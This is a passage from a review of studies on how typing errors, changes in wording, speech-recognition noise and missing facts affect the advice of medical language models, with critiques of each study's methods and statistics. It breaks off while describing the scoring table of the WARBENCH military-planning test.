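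Typing errors lowered diagnostic accuracy by 7.0 points with the original descriptions, 7.3 with one question, 6.5 in the longer conversations and 7.5 with the summaries. Accuracy fell about as much with the original descriptions as in the conversations, so the figures don't support the conclusion by Gourabathina and colleagues that conversation amplifies the problem. The contrast with the patient messages more likely comes from the difference in task. A model that misreads one symptom may name the wrong disease and still correctly say that the patient should see a doctor.

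The losses are also surprisingly uniform. The team made seven kinds of change to these cases in each of the four forms, and all 28 combinations lowered accuracy by 5.2 to 9.1 points. Swapping the patient's gender lowered accuracy as much as misspelling the text. So did converting everything to lowercase, which had no effect on any of the 28 models that Ganesh and colleagues tested on short commands. Such similar losses from such different changes may share a cause unrelated to the wording, such as a difference in how the team processed the changed cases. Running the unchanged cases again through the same steps as the changed ones would test this.

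### Women and men

Gourabathina and colleagues also compared female and male patients. After most of the changes, the models flipped their advice about clinic visits more often for women, and more often wrongly stopped recommending a visit for them. Advice about managing at home varied more for men, but women were more likely to be wrongly told to stay at home. With extra spaces in the text, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

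These comparisons involve different patients with different complaints. If the women in the data more often had borderline complaints, the advice to them would flip more often even if gender had no effect on it.

The team then removed all signs of gender and asked each model to guess it. The best model was right only 55% of the time, yet advice differed between patients a model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. The gender a model guesses may affect its advice, or both the guess and the advice may depend on the illness. GPT-4 did not recommend urgent action for any of the OncQA patients it guessed were female, which suggests that its guesses were related to severity.

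*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test that found less of a gender gap. It compared accuracy for patients who were originally female and originally male, before and after a gender swap. Most gaps were not significant. The exception was MedGemma-27B, Google's medical model, which was consistently less accurate for women when judging whether they needed a visit. A hospital should therefore check the particular model it plans to use.

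### Whether doctors shift too

If doctors also change their advice when a patient writes differently, some instability in a model is no worse than current practice. *The MedPerturb Dataset*, from the same MIT group, tests whether they do, using 200 cases in 800 versions. The readers were 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. Three of them read each version, and none saw two versions of the same case. The four models were again GPT-4, two Llama models and a Palmyra-Med model.

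Half of the cases had changes in gender or tone, and none had typing errors. The students recommended managing at home far more often than the models did, by about 37 percentage points. To compare stability, the researchers used mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other:

MI = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the changed version, and the sum covers the four combinations of yes and no. The students scored higher on nearly every comparison, so the researchers concluded that gender and tone affect models more than people.

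Mutual information understates the stability of a model that nearly always gives the same answer. A model that recommends managing at home in 2% of cases and never changes its answer scores only 0.14 bits, because its answers vary so little. A less stable model that recommends it in half of cases and changes its answer in one case out of five scores higher, at 0.28 bits. The models in this test almost never recommended managing at home, so their low scores are weak evidence of instability.

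For the other 100 cases, GPT-4 turned the description into a conversation or a summary of one. The students' recommendations shifted much more than the models' did. When students read summaries, they recommended that patients manage at home over 30% more often and ordered about 20% fewer tests and other resources. Random disagreement between students can't explain a shift in one direction. The summaries may have left out or played down symptoms. If so, the students responded sensibly to what they read, and a hospital that uses AI summaries would have a problem it could not find by testing the model's own advice.

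*Sense and Sensitivity* replaced the students with ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, and used five somewhat newer models. The changes in tone were also milder. In the paper's example of colorful language, the only change is the added word "really". GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but its accuracy fell by about 10 points with colorful language. The physicians' accuracy fell by about 5 points on the same two datasets.

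Some of the physicians' drop in score is an artifact of the scoring. The correct answer was the majority vote of three physicians on the original case, so each physician's answer to the original helped set the standard, but their answer to the changed version did not. Physicians would therefore score lower on the changed version even if the wording had no effect on them.

The researchers also repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average across all the changes, Llama-3.3-70B lost 3.5 and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. This is good evidence that changes in wording can affect models' answers even when they don't affect physicians' answers. It can't show that physicians are more stable in general, because the analysis excluded cases where their majority answer changed. That answer differed between versions in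 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the change. Different physicians read the two versions, so much of this difference may be ordinary disagreement between physicians. Measuring how much would require a second group of physicians to read the unchanged cases.

### Evidence that models cope with misspellings

Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*. They added typing errors, replaced words with others that sound alike ("decease" for "disease"), or removed words. Performance was stable or improved in 151 of 270 results (55.9%). It fell by more than half in 15 results (5.6%), a drop they call catastrophic.

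The 270 results come from 72 combinations of model, task, type of change and amount of change. The researchers scored most tasks with four related measures, such as accuracy and F1, and counted each score as a separate result. Counting each combination once gives almost the same overall proportions, and shows how the types of change differ.

| Change | Improved | Stable | Worse | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
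| Typing errors | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Removing words did the most harm, which is expected because a missing word is harder to recover than a misspelled one. If the removed word named the disease, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model handles noise poorly.

The models judged the emotion in tweets, sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, and answered questions about hospital discharge notes. None of these three tasks involved advising a patient. The emotion in a tweet can still be clear when several letters are missing. The models were an unspecified version of GPT, a Llama model, and BlueBERT, an older and much smaller model for medical text. GPT produced 12 of the 15 catastrophic results, nine of them on the tweets.

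The definition of "stable" is also loose. It covers any loss smaller than 5% of the original score, so a model that falls from 90% accuracy to 86% counts as stable even though it makes 40% more errors.

Some of the improvements have little to do with medicine. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the official label "digestive system disease". The model labeled it a neoplasm (tumor), which counted as wrong even though gallbladder cancer is a neoplasm. When the program garbled the word "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the official label, which raised its score.

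The amount of noise was extreme. Typing errors ranged from 10% to 50%, and the program changed 20% to 50% of the letters in each selected word. The paper describes the percentages as shares of characters in one place and of words in another. For comparison, Joshi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 14% of health searches contain a typing error. A clinic could have learned little about ordinary messages if models had failed at these levels. But the models often did not fail, so the study is fairly good evidence that they can sort medical text by topic despite ordinary misspellings.

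Two older tests had similar results. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a 2024 benchmark, RAmBLA, in which GPT-4 kept its score on medical questions even with three characters changed. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that errors in the text of 100 medical questions did not significantly change GPT-4's score. GPT-4 did significantly worse when the questions used colloquial language, while physicians did well on both.

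Alkaeed's own experiments are weak evidence for the claim that rewording medical questions makes models unreliable. One of the supposedly equivalent replacements changes "auscultation", the act of listening to the heart or lungs, to "stethoscope".

### How a low flip rate can hide a failure

A low flip rate, meaning that typing errors rarely change a model's advice, is only reassuring if the model is also accurate on both the original messages and the versions with errors. A model that tells every patient to go to the emergency department has a flip rate of zero, but if 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients need emergency referral, it sends the other 800 to hospital unnecessarily.

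In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested seven models on 240 cases in six groups of 40. The changes included irrelevant details, everyday language, emotional language, events told out of order, and patients who contradict their own test results, but none was a typing error. Their flip rate counts only cases that a model got right in the clean version.

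One of the models was a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, which stores its numbers less precisely so that it can run on cheaper hardware. When patients contradicted their test results, it flipped only 5% of its originally correct answers, compared with 27% for GPT-5. But it was very poor at extracting facts from messages full of irrelevant details, scoring 1.06 on the researchers' index against 4.98 for GPT-5. Shen and colleagues conclude that its low flip rate hid a collapse in performance. They compare it to advanced liver disease, in which some blood tests return to normal because few liver cells remain to release the enzymes that the tests measure.

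Their supplementary data contradict this account. With the contradictory patients, the compressed model was right in 37 of 40 cases and GPT-5 in 29. The compressed model picked out the most urgent problem in 39 of 40 cases. Its judgments on the two tests that produced the flip rates were stable because they were mostly correct.

The extraction index is also hard to trust. The paper defines it as

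MI = recall × purity / log₁₀(tokens + 1)

where recall is the share of the important facts that the model reported, purity is the share of its reported facts that were correct, and tokens is the length of its answer. (This MI stands for "metabolic index" and has nothing to do with mutual information.) Recall and purity can't exceed 1, so an answer of ten tokens can score at most 0.96, and a longer one scores less. A score of 4.98 is impossible under this formula, so the researchers must have scaled their results in some way that the formula omits.

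Even with the right scaling, a low index would not prove that a model missed facts. On the clean messages, all seven models reported between 92.5% and 95% of the important facts. Yet the compressed model's index was only about half of GPT-5's, so the difference must have come from wrong or irrelevant additions or from longer answers, which can also be faults.

The warning about low flip rates is still correct, and the medical students' comparison illustrates the risk better. Models that almost never recommend managing at home can rarely flip on that question. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice from 11 models, similarly finds that a model can look safer by missing fewer serious cases while referring more people unnecessarily. It also includes messages that leave out a necessary fact, where the right response is a question, but many of the models gave advice anyway. For the chest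 pain patient who doesn't say when the pain stopped, such a model might give the same advice with and without typing errors, and never ask for the missing fact.

### Results on newer models

Shen and colleagues' test of everyday language comes closest to how patients write. In one message, a patient worries at length about hair loss and mentions a scraped knee, then adds that their chest "suddenly stabbed with pain". GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max each identified the most urgent problem in 39 of 40 clean cases and 38 of 40 in everyday language. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 38 to 31. A version of it with extra medical training changed its answer even more often, so such training does not guarantee that a small model understands patients.

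The cases were fairly easy for the large models, and 40 are too few to find a failure that affects one patient in a hundred. Even so, the result suggests that the instability of the 2023 models does not reliably predict how the best models now handle informal writing. Zhao and Yang (2026) still warn in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* that models may misinterpret clinical details when patients describe symptoms in everyday words.

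Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested whether the phrasing of a patient's question changes the answers of eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model summaries of the relevant clinical trials and asked either "Does this treatment work?" or "Does this treatment not work?" The conclusion should be the same either way, but the two answers agreed in 72.0% of pairs.

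But when Yun and colleagues asked the same positively worded question twice, the answers agreed in only 76.2% of pairs. Switching to negative wording therefore added about 4 percentage points of disagreement to the nearly 24 already there. The effect is statistically clear, but a patient is much more likely to get a different conclusion from asking again than from the negative wording. Everyday language did not significantly increase the effect of the wording, while repeated pressure over a conversation did make the answers less consistent.

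The newest models in these medical studies date from late 2025, and companies have since released stronger ones. Kelly and colleagues tested late-2026 models, and their results suggest that consistency has improved but is not perfect, although their questions were not patient messages.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of outcome. By Joshi and colleagues' rule, the MIT result for written messages would count as stable because overall accuracy did not change, but the MIT team reported it as a problem because individual patients got different advice. The diagnostic result would count as a decline under either approach, since a loss of 7 points is always more than 5% of the original score.

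The MIT team probably found more harm than Joshi and colleagues because the tasks differed. The emotion in a tweet can be clear despite many misspellings, while the decision to manage an illness at home may depend on one symptom. Error rates can't explain the difference, because the MIT team's typing errors were lighter, and neither can the age of the models, since both studies used old ones. Model age may help to explain why Shen and colleagues found so little harm from everyday language, but they used other cases and asked a different question, so the comparison is only suggestive.

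A baseline matters most for flip rates. The MIT team and Yun and colleagues measured one, but Shen and colleagues did not, so some of GPT-5's flips might have occurred without any contradiction in the text, even at temperature 0. GPT-5 also got five questions right in the changed version that it had got wrong in the clean one, which partly offset its nine flips.

A fair comparison would test old and new models on the same patient messages, both clean and with real typing errors added at a realistic rate. The models would make a decision that matters, such as whether to refer the patient for emergency care. One group of physicians would read the clean messages, a second would read the changed ones, and a third would read the clean ones again, to provide a baseline for how much physicians' decisions differ without added errors.

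*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) shows one way to check rewritten messages. A language model rewrote 60 cases in a patient's voice, and a physician who had not seen the test results compared each rewrite with the original for accuracy and urgency. The paper also re-examines an earlier finding that a health chatbot underestimated 51.6% of emergencies. That figure came from 33 of 64 responses, which covered only four emergencies in 16 variants each.

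The comparison would have to be large. Suppose noise changes a model's referral decision for 7% of the patients who need emergency care. Detecting a 2-percentage-point rise in missed referrals would then take about 1,370 such patients, by Miller's formula. The MIT study had about 208 written messages, and many of those patients did not need urgent care.

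## How speech recognition errors reach the decision

When a patient phones the clinic, speech recognition software transcribes the call for a language model, which turns the transcript into a note, a triage label or an answer. The model usually receives no audio, so it can't check a doubtful word against the recording.

The table shows four such errors, shortened from examples in *Beyond WER*.

| Error | What the patient said | What the transcript contains | Possible effect |
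|---|---|---|---|
| Lost negation | I don't see that larger circular rash | I see that larger circular rash | The note lists a symptom that the patient denied |
| Changed unit | Breathless after three or four flights of stairs | Breathless after three or four steps | A mild limitation looks severe |
| Changed time | Intense pain for the last two hours | Intense pain for the last two days | The case looks less urgent |
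| Invented speech | An ache in the right ankle | The same, plus a question about blood in the stool and "I take Metformin" | The note lists a diabetes drug that the patient never mentioned |

Repetition offers some protection against recognition errors. When a doctor repeats a time or a dose back to the patient, the software has another chance to get it right. *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation* describes a test of eight note-writing systems on transcripts with inserted errors. Repetition in the conversation let the systems recover from 38.6% of the errors. Flipped negations and confusions between similar-sounding medical terms were more likely to reach the note when nobody had repeated the fact. An error in a short phone message is therefore riskier than one in a long consultation.

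### A paired test with 272 consultations

The researchers behind *Beyond WER* tested the whole chain in June 2026. They used 272 recordings of simulated consultations in English, about 52 hours in all, and mixed two kinds of noise into each one. The ambient noise came from offices, cafeterias and traffic, and the background speech came from recordings of other people talking. They set the volume by the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels (dB):

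SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the noise)

At 15 dB, the mildest level, the consultation audio is about 32 times as powerful as the noise. At 10 dB it is ten times as powerful, and at 5 dB about three times.

Whisper-large-v3 transcribed every version. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, then wrote a structured note with a triage label on a three-level scale. The researchers kept the model, its instructions and its settings the same so that only the transcript changed.

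GPT-5.2 listed the medical facts in the human transcripts, and physicians corrected the lists. GPT-5.2 then compared each note with its list and scored it from 1 to 5. The paper defines a note as unsafe if it scores 1 or 2, which means it has at least one major error that could plausibly increase risk, such as a missing warning sign or a wrong number.

| Audio | Inserted words, per 100 spoken | Conversations with a negation error | Triage label same as with clean audio | Unsafe notes |
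|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.0 | 19.1% | – | 13.6% |
| Ambient noise, 15 dB | 2.5 | 20.2% | 93.0% | 27.2% |
| Ambient noise, 10 dB | 2.3 | 26.1% | 92.6% | 25.7% |
| Ambient noise, 5 dB | 2.3 | 39.7% | 91.5% | 40.4% |
| Background speech, 15 dB | 4.7 | 34.9% | 91.9% | 66.9% |
| Background speech, 10 dB | 8.3 | 37.5% | 91.5% | 78.7% |
| Background speech, 5 dB | 14.6 | 51.1% | 82.0% | 91.5% |

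Mild ambient noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 points, from 16.54% on clean audio to 17.25%, but the number of unsafe notes doubled from 37 to 74. Chance alone would produce an increase this large less than once in 1,000 tests, even if the 74 included none of the original 37. Louder noise raised the word error rate to 18.02% and then 20.63%.

A transcript can change more than a small rise in word error rate suggests. Noise may cause the software to get "hours" wrong but correctly transcribe an unimportant word it had missed before, so the number of word errors stays the same. With mild ambient noise, the researchers counted 273 new factual errors in the notes for every 100 additional word errors. One wrong word seldom causes nearly three false statements, so many of the new factual errors probably came from words that changed without adding to the word error count.

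The researchers' figures only partly support their claim that errors in a few important words, especially negations, cause much of the harm. With mild ambient noise, the number of conversations with a negation error rose from 52 to 55, far too little to explain 37 more unsafe notes. When louder noise lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from 15 to 10 dB, 16 more conversations had negation errors, but there were four fewer unsafe notes. Errors in numbers, units and times may explain much of the remaining harm, but the researchers don't count them separately in the main results.

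Background speech caused far more errors than ambient noise, with word error rates of 30.00% at 10 dB and 54.68% at 5 dB. At 5 dB, it also increased the number of inserted words almost fivefold, whereas ambient noise slightly reduced the number. Some of those insertions may be accurate transcriptions of the wrong person. If someone in the waiting room says "I take Metformin", a transcript without reliable speaker labels contains little to indicate that the patient didn't say it. A clinic with this problem might gain more from closing the door or moving the microphone closer than from using a better language model.

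### How far to trust the unsafe rates

Some of the published scores are impossible under the paper's definition of an unsafe note. With mild background speech, 66.9% of notes were unsafe. If all of those scored 2 and every other note scored 5, the average could be at most 2.99, but the reported average is 3.92. Counting scores of 3 as unsafe would raise the maximum only to 3.66. Either the unsafe group includes notes that scored 4, which the scoring guide describes as having only minor deviations, or the averages and the unsafe rates come from different scores.

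The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The average score also fell, from 4.62 on clean audio to 4.45 with mild ambient noise and 3.92 with mild background speech. Noise made the notes worse by both measures, and background speech did more harm than ambient noise. But 27% is not a reliable estimate of the share of notes that would endanger a patient, because GPT-5.2 did all the scoring. Having physicians score a sample would help settle what the rate means.

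The 13.6% for clean audio combines errors by Whisper, which already got about one word in six wrong, with errors the language model would have made from a perfect transcript. The researchers did not give the model the human transcripts, which would have separated the two.

They also did not rerun the clean recordings to get a resampling baseline. This matters more for measures that count differences from the clean run than for the unsafe rate, because a rerun should produce about as many unsafe notes as the original run. With mild ambient noise, 44.1% of conversations had at least one false safety-critical flag that the clean version did not have, but some of those flags might also have appeared on a clean rerun.

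The triage labels stayed mostly stable. Mild ambient noise changed 19 of 272 labels, and only the loudest background speech changed many more (49). In 21 conversations, the system underestimated the urgency with the loudest background speech but not with clean audio. A clinic that monitored only the labels would notice little wrong at milder noise levels, even as the notes got worse. Because there are only three triage labels, a note can contain a serious error and still get the same label.

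### Requiring a quotation for every important claim

The researchers also tried to reduce the harm without retraining the model. One run of Qwen3 drafts the note and attaches a word-for-word quotation from the transcript to each safety-relevant entry. A second run checks the draft and may only remove unsupported content. A simple program then discards any quotation that does not occur exactly in the transcript and empties high-stakes fields left without a quotation.

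In tests of this at 5 dB, the share of unsafe notes fell from 91.5% to 71.0% with background speech and from 40.4% to 33.5% with ambient noise. Triage labels also moved slightly closer to those from clean audio.

Most of the unsafe notes remained, probably because the check compares the note with the transcript and not with the audio. It can remove a symptom that the language model made up, but not an error such as "two days" or "I take Metformin" that is already in the transcript, because the quotation matches exactly. Emptying fields also carries a risk, because a blank allergy field is safer than a false one only if the doctor notices the blank and asks.

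### What clinicians consider harmful

*WER is Unaware* compares standard metrics with clinicians' judgments of individual errors. Two clinicians read 298 patient utterances in their original and transcribed forms, along with the preceding turns of the conversation. Of these, 123 came from real calls in which an automated agent followed up on cataract operations, and 175 from mock consultations with a general practitioner. The clinicians gave a 0 if the error had no impact, a 1 if its impact was minimal, and a 2 if it changed their understanding of the patient's condition with significant clinical impact.

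The experts agreed on 79% of the utterances before discussing their differences. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.54 out of 1. Most disagreements were about whether an error had minimal impact or none. Even experts therefore can't give an exact count of harmful errors, though they disagree less about the serious ones.

The researchers then checked whether each metric gave worse scores to transcripts with significant errors than to harmless ones. The differences in score were generally small. Metrics that use a trained model to compare meaning did best, word error rate was less consistent, and metrics such as BLEU that count shared word sequences did worst. Even a metric that compares meaning can give a good score to a transcript in which "is" has become "isn't", because the topic stays the same.

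The choice of utterances made the task harder for word error rate. The researchers left out every perfect transcription, so no metric could score better by rating error-free transcripts as harmless. They also deliberately added mock-consultation utterances with error rates of at least 40%, which brought the average to about 51%. The result is good evidence that word error rate is a poor way to rank faulty transcriptions by harm. It is weaker evidence against using the rate to compare two speech recognition products over thousands of utterances, where a large difference may still be informative.

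Clinicians can't read every transcript, so the researchers also adapted Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate errors. A program automatically improved the model's instructions, using 218 of the rated examples for training and 30 for validation. On the remaining 50, the model matched the final human ratings 90% of the time, with a 95% interval from 82% to 96%. The clinicians' first ratings matched 94% and 80% of the time, but the final ratings came out of their discussion, so this comparison favors them. The method is promising, but 50 cases are too few to show how often it would miss a dangerous error.

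### Which tasks tolerate which errors

The effect of a wrong word also depends on the language model's task. *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (Shapira, Chazan and Cohen, 2025) introduces ENDow, a framework for measuring this. A synthetic voice reads a transcript aloud, and a program adds echo and increasingly loud office noise. Whisper transcribes each version, and a language model performs the same task on all of them.

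The framework calculates a noise-toleration point, the lowest word error rate at which a model scores significantly worse than it does on the correct transcript. Four fairly small models, including GPT-4o-mini, summarized long meetings about as well as they did from correct transcripts until the word error rate reached roughly 20%, though the noise-toleration point ranged from 7% to 30% depending on the model.

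A clinic should not treat 20% as a safe limit. The toleration point is lower when researchers have more data, because a larger test can detect a smaller decline. A summary of a long meeting can also be good overall despite one lost "not". In an example from Shapira and colleagues, "The train from Boston is leaving at ten" first becomes "The train from Boston is leaving on time", and later "Rain in Austin indeed". A reader would probably question the last version, so the smaller first error is more likely to make somebody miss the train.

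Noise seemed to matter little when the models labeled each utterance as a statement, a question or another type, but probably only because they did this task poorly even with the correct transcript.

To find out which words matter, Shapira and colleagues corrected one type of word at a time and left all other errors in place. They compared the improvement in the task with the reduction in word error rate. With the sign chosen so that improvements are positive, the effectiveness at one noise level is

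e = [(s₁ − s₀) / s] / √(w₀ − w₁)

where s₀ and s₁ are the task scores before and after the correction, w₀ and w₁ are the word error rates, and s is the score on the correct transcript. The final figure is the average over all noise levels. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Words corrected | Summarizing | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.499 | 0.311 |
| Nouns | 0.305 | 0.211 |
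| Adjectives | 0.135 | 0.120 |
| Verbs | 0.073 | 0.090 |
| Adverbs | −0.023 | 0.071 |

In question answering, correcting names was the most effective repair for all four models. The ranking of repairs was less consistent in summarization. With Llama 3, for example, correcting adverbs scored higher than correcting nouns.

The ranking may not carry over to medicine, because it comes from meetings, interviews and court cases. In the chest pain message, whether the time of the last episode matters depends on the verb "stopped". A developer could use the same method on recorded consultations to find which errors to fix first. Recordings of real patients would be better than a synthetic voice, since Ravichander and colleagues found much larger losses with human speakers.

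### A voice chatbot for community health workers

Some systems add a search step between the transcript and the language model. Kumar, Reddy and Reddy, in *Evaluating Robustness in LLM-based Medical Chatbots*, tested a chatbot for India's community health workers, who advise families on pregnancy and child health. The chatbot searches government training manuals for the five pages closest in meaning to the question. The model must answer only from those pages or reply that it has no answer. A misheard medical term can therefore cause the search to return the wrong pages before the language model starts.

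Health workers in two districts of Uttar Pradesh recorded 1,026 questions in Hindi. Five language models gave 4% to 8% more "no answer" replies when given transcripts from speech recognition software than when given the correct text. The transcription errors often affected medical terms. For example, "colostrum", the first breast milk, became "chlorostem", and "asphyxia" became "X physia".

A refusal is usually safer than a wrong answer, but it still leaves the health worker without the information. The researchers also had a model rate, from 0 to 1, how similar the answers to the two versions of each question were. The average was 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini and between 0.52 and 0.73 for the four smaller models. These scores don't measure how many of the new answers were dangerous. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had run the correct text again.

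In a separate experiment with typed English questions, GPT-4o-mini refused more often than the other models when the text contained errors. It also declined 532 of 533 questions unrelated to health, while two of the smaller models tried to answer more than a quarter of them. Refusing more often makes wrong answers less likely, but a health worker whose question is badly transcribed may have to ask again.

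### Caribbean emergency calls: an untested design

*TRIDENT* proposes a system that would use doubtful transcripts as a signal to tell dispatchers when to listen to the recording instead of relying on the text. Speech recognition works poorly for many Caribbean callers, and the system's designers expect errors to remain. In a study that the proposal cites, Whisper had a word error rate of 89% on Jamaican Patois, which fell to 30% after training on local speech.

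It would calculate a confidence score from the probabilities that the speech recognition model gives to the N tokens in a transcript:

C = exp[(1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, audio)]

The confidence score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If it fell below 0.7, the system would advise the dispatcher to listen to the call. Two other scores would measure how urgent the words are and how distressed the voice sounds. A call with low confidence and high distress would go to the top of the queue, even if the transcript contained nothing urgent. Processing would take 45 to 60 seconds, so the designers intend the system mainly for disasters, when callers have to wait anyway.

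The design has not been validated on real emergency calls. One of its two visible weaknesses is that an average over a whole transcript can hide one doubtful word. If 32 tokens each have a probability of 0.98 and the token for "days" has 0.3, the score is still about 0.95, so the system would not flag the error.

The other weakness affects calm callers with strong accents. The urgency score depends on the transcript, and a garbled transcript may not contain a recognizable emergency. If the caller also sounds calm, all three scores are low, and the design puts the call in the ordinary queue with a note to check the audio quality. A test should include such callers, because a trained first responder may well report a fatal accident in a steady voice.

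### Pilots' readbacks: tested on typed text

Pilots repeat a controller's instructions aloud so that the controller can catch misunderstandings. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks these readbacks automatically. A small classifier suggests whether a readback is correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard or not a readback at all. Qwen3-14B then compares the instruction and the reply in detail and can change the label. On 1,140 pairs of transmissions, the system chose the right label 91.05% of the time. The language model raised accuracy on incorrect readbacks from 72.39% to 91.05%, mostly by detecting small differences in numbers.

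This result was tested on transcripts typed by trained controllers, not on speech recognition output, and the researchers made the faulty readbacks by altering correct ones. They also report that the system corrected 96.63% of faulty readbacks. That figure includes 284 "incorrect" readbacks, but the test set contains only 268, so it probably describes the pairs the system labeled as faulty. If so, it leaves out the errors the system missed.

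Speech recognition would make the task much harder, because an error in either transmission can look like a pilot's mistake. Suppose an instruction contains a three-digit flight number and a three-digit heading, and the pilot repeats all six digits correctly. At the word error rates of the best system in the Airbus competition, 5.5% for controllers and 10.5% for pilots, the chance that at least one of the 12 digits is wrong is

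1 − 0.945⁶ × 0.895⁶ ≈ 0.63

The true share would probably be lower, since errors tend to cluster in the worst transmissions. Even so, a controller who got false alarms for a large share of correct readbacks would soon ignore the alarms. The software could also transcribe a pilot's wrong heading as the right one, which would hide the error the system should catch.

### What to measure besides word error rate

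A clinic that wants to test a speech-based aid should first count errors in the facts that decisions depend on. For each kind of fact, such as negations, doses, times and drug names, it can divide the number the software lost or changed by the number people said. It should count invented facts separately for each conversation, because the speakers never said them.

The test should also score the final output against the right action for the patient, using three versions of each case: a careful human transcript, a software transcript of clear audio, and a software transcript of audio recorded where the clinic will use the system. The figures below are invented.

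| Input to the language model | Unsafe outputs | Increase | Likely source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human transcript | 3% | – | – |
| Software transcript, clear audio | 8% | 5 points | Speech recognition |
| Software transcript, working audio | 15% | 7 points | Room, microphone or phone line |

In this example, a perfect language model would remove only the first 3 points, unless it could also detect or correct errors in the transcript. The clinic would do better to start with the microphones. It should run each version more than once and have clinicians check a sample of the scores.

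The test should also record what the system does when the transcript is wrong. A system that asks "Did you say two hours?" may be safer than one that makes fewer errors but never asks. The test should report the share of harmful errors that lead to a question, a refusal or a warning, and the share of correct transcripts that trigger one of these needlessly.

All of these figures need a breakdown by speaker and by urgency. *Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test* describes a 2025 British trial that used simulated consultations with actors and separate recordings of people with speech impairments. The note-writing system performed about equally well across communication styles and most accents, but clearly worse with some speech characteristics. The clinic's test should include enough people with those characteristics to report their results separately.

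## Missing, outdated and contradictory information in military and legal tests

A misspelled message usually contains the same facts as a clean one, so a good model should answer both the same way. When a fact is missing, outdated or contradicted by another report, the right answer may change, and the best response may be to ask a question, attach a condition to the advice, or decline. A test that rewards unchanged answers would therefore give full marks to a model that guessed.

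The chest pain message can go wrong in each of these ways.

| Fault | What the clinic's model receives | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | "It stopped and I feel fine now" | Ask when the pain stopped |
| Outdated fact | "It stopped two hours ago", in a note from yesterday | Work out the real time from the note's date, and ask whether the pain has returned |
| Contradiction | "Two hours ago" in the message, "two days ago" in a phone transcript | Point out the conflict, and treat the case as an emergency until someone resolves it |

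In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) describe the information that reaches military commanders as incomplete, confusing and continually changing.

### How to score an answer when a fact is missing

Testers need a new correct answer for every altered case. An expert who has not seen the original should read the altered text and decide whether the missing fact matters. It matters if its plausible values would lead to different actions. For example, if a patient's chest pain has stopped, the right action may depend on when the last episode occurred.

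Decision theory gives a rule for when to ask. Let P(v) be the probability that the missing fact has the value v, and L(a, v) the harm that action a does in that case. Without asking, the best available action has an expected harm of

H₀ = minₐ Σᵥ P(v) L(a, v)

If someone can supply the fact at a cost k, such as a delay, the expected harm is

H₁ = k + Σᵥ P(v) minₐ L(a, v)

The model should ask a question when H₁ is smaller than H₀. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the patient had pain in the last 12 hours, which would make the case an emergency. A missed emergency does 100 units of harm, an unnecessary emergency referral does 5, and asking a question does k = 1. Without asking, the expected harm is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 if the model refers the patient and 0.3 × 100 = 30 if it doesn't, so H₀ is the smaller value, 3.5. Asking leads to the right action either way, so H₁ is only 1. But if the patient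 is slow to reply and the delay raises k above 3.5, the model should refer the patient at once.

Some questions have no available answer. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an enemy's next move to predicting a coin toss, where more data would not remove the uncertainty. In such cases, the best advice is a plan that works under several possibilities, with a clear statement of what it depends on.

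The next table compares two invented models on 100 complete cases and on the same cases with a decisive fact removed.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete cases: right answer | 90 | 88 |
| Complete cases: needless question | 0 | 5 |
| Incomplete cases: same answer as the answer key for the complete case | 80 | 15 |
| Incomplete cases: asks for the missing fact | 0 | 75 |

If a test kept the old answer key, the two models would score 80 and 15 on the incomplete cases instead of the correct 0 and 75. The test also needs complete cases, because otherwise a model that always asked for more information would get a perfect score.

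When a model asks for missing information, its question has to be specific. "When did the pain stop?" deserves more credit than "Can you tell me more?" The tester can then supply the fact and score the final advice, since a model may ask a good question and misuse the answer. When reports contradict each other, a model should get credit for pointing out the conflict and giving a reason to trust one report over the other, such as a later date.

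### WARBENCH: military plans from incomplete reports

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. In one scenario, government troops have to reopen a supply road, but rebels hold a six-story building beside a crowded maternity hospital. The tested model writes a plan in its own words, and three language models score it.

| Part of the plan | Points | Requirement for full points |
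|---|---|---|
| Target selection | 0–3 | Identifies all priority targets |
| Resource allocation | 0–3 | Assigns the best mix of forces |
| Timing | 0–2 | Puts the steps in the best order |
| Force preservation | 0–2 | Protects its own troops as well as possible |

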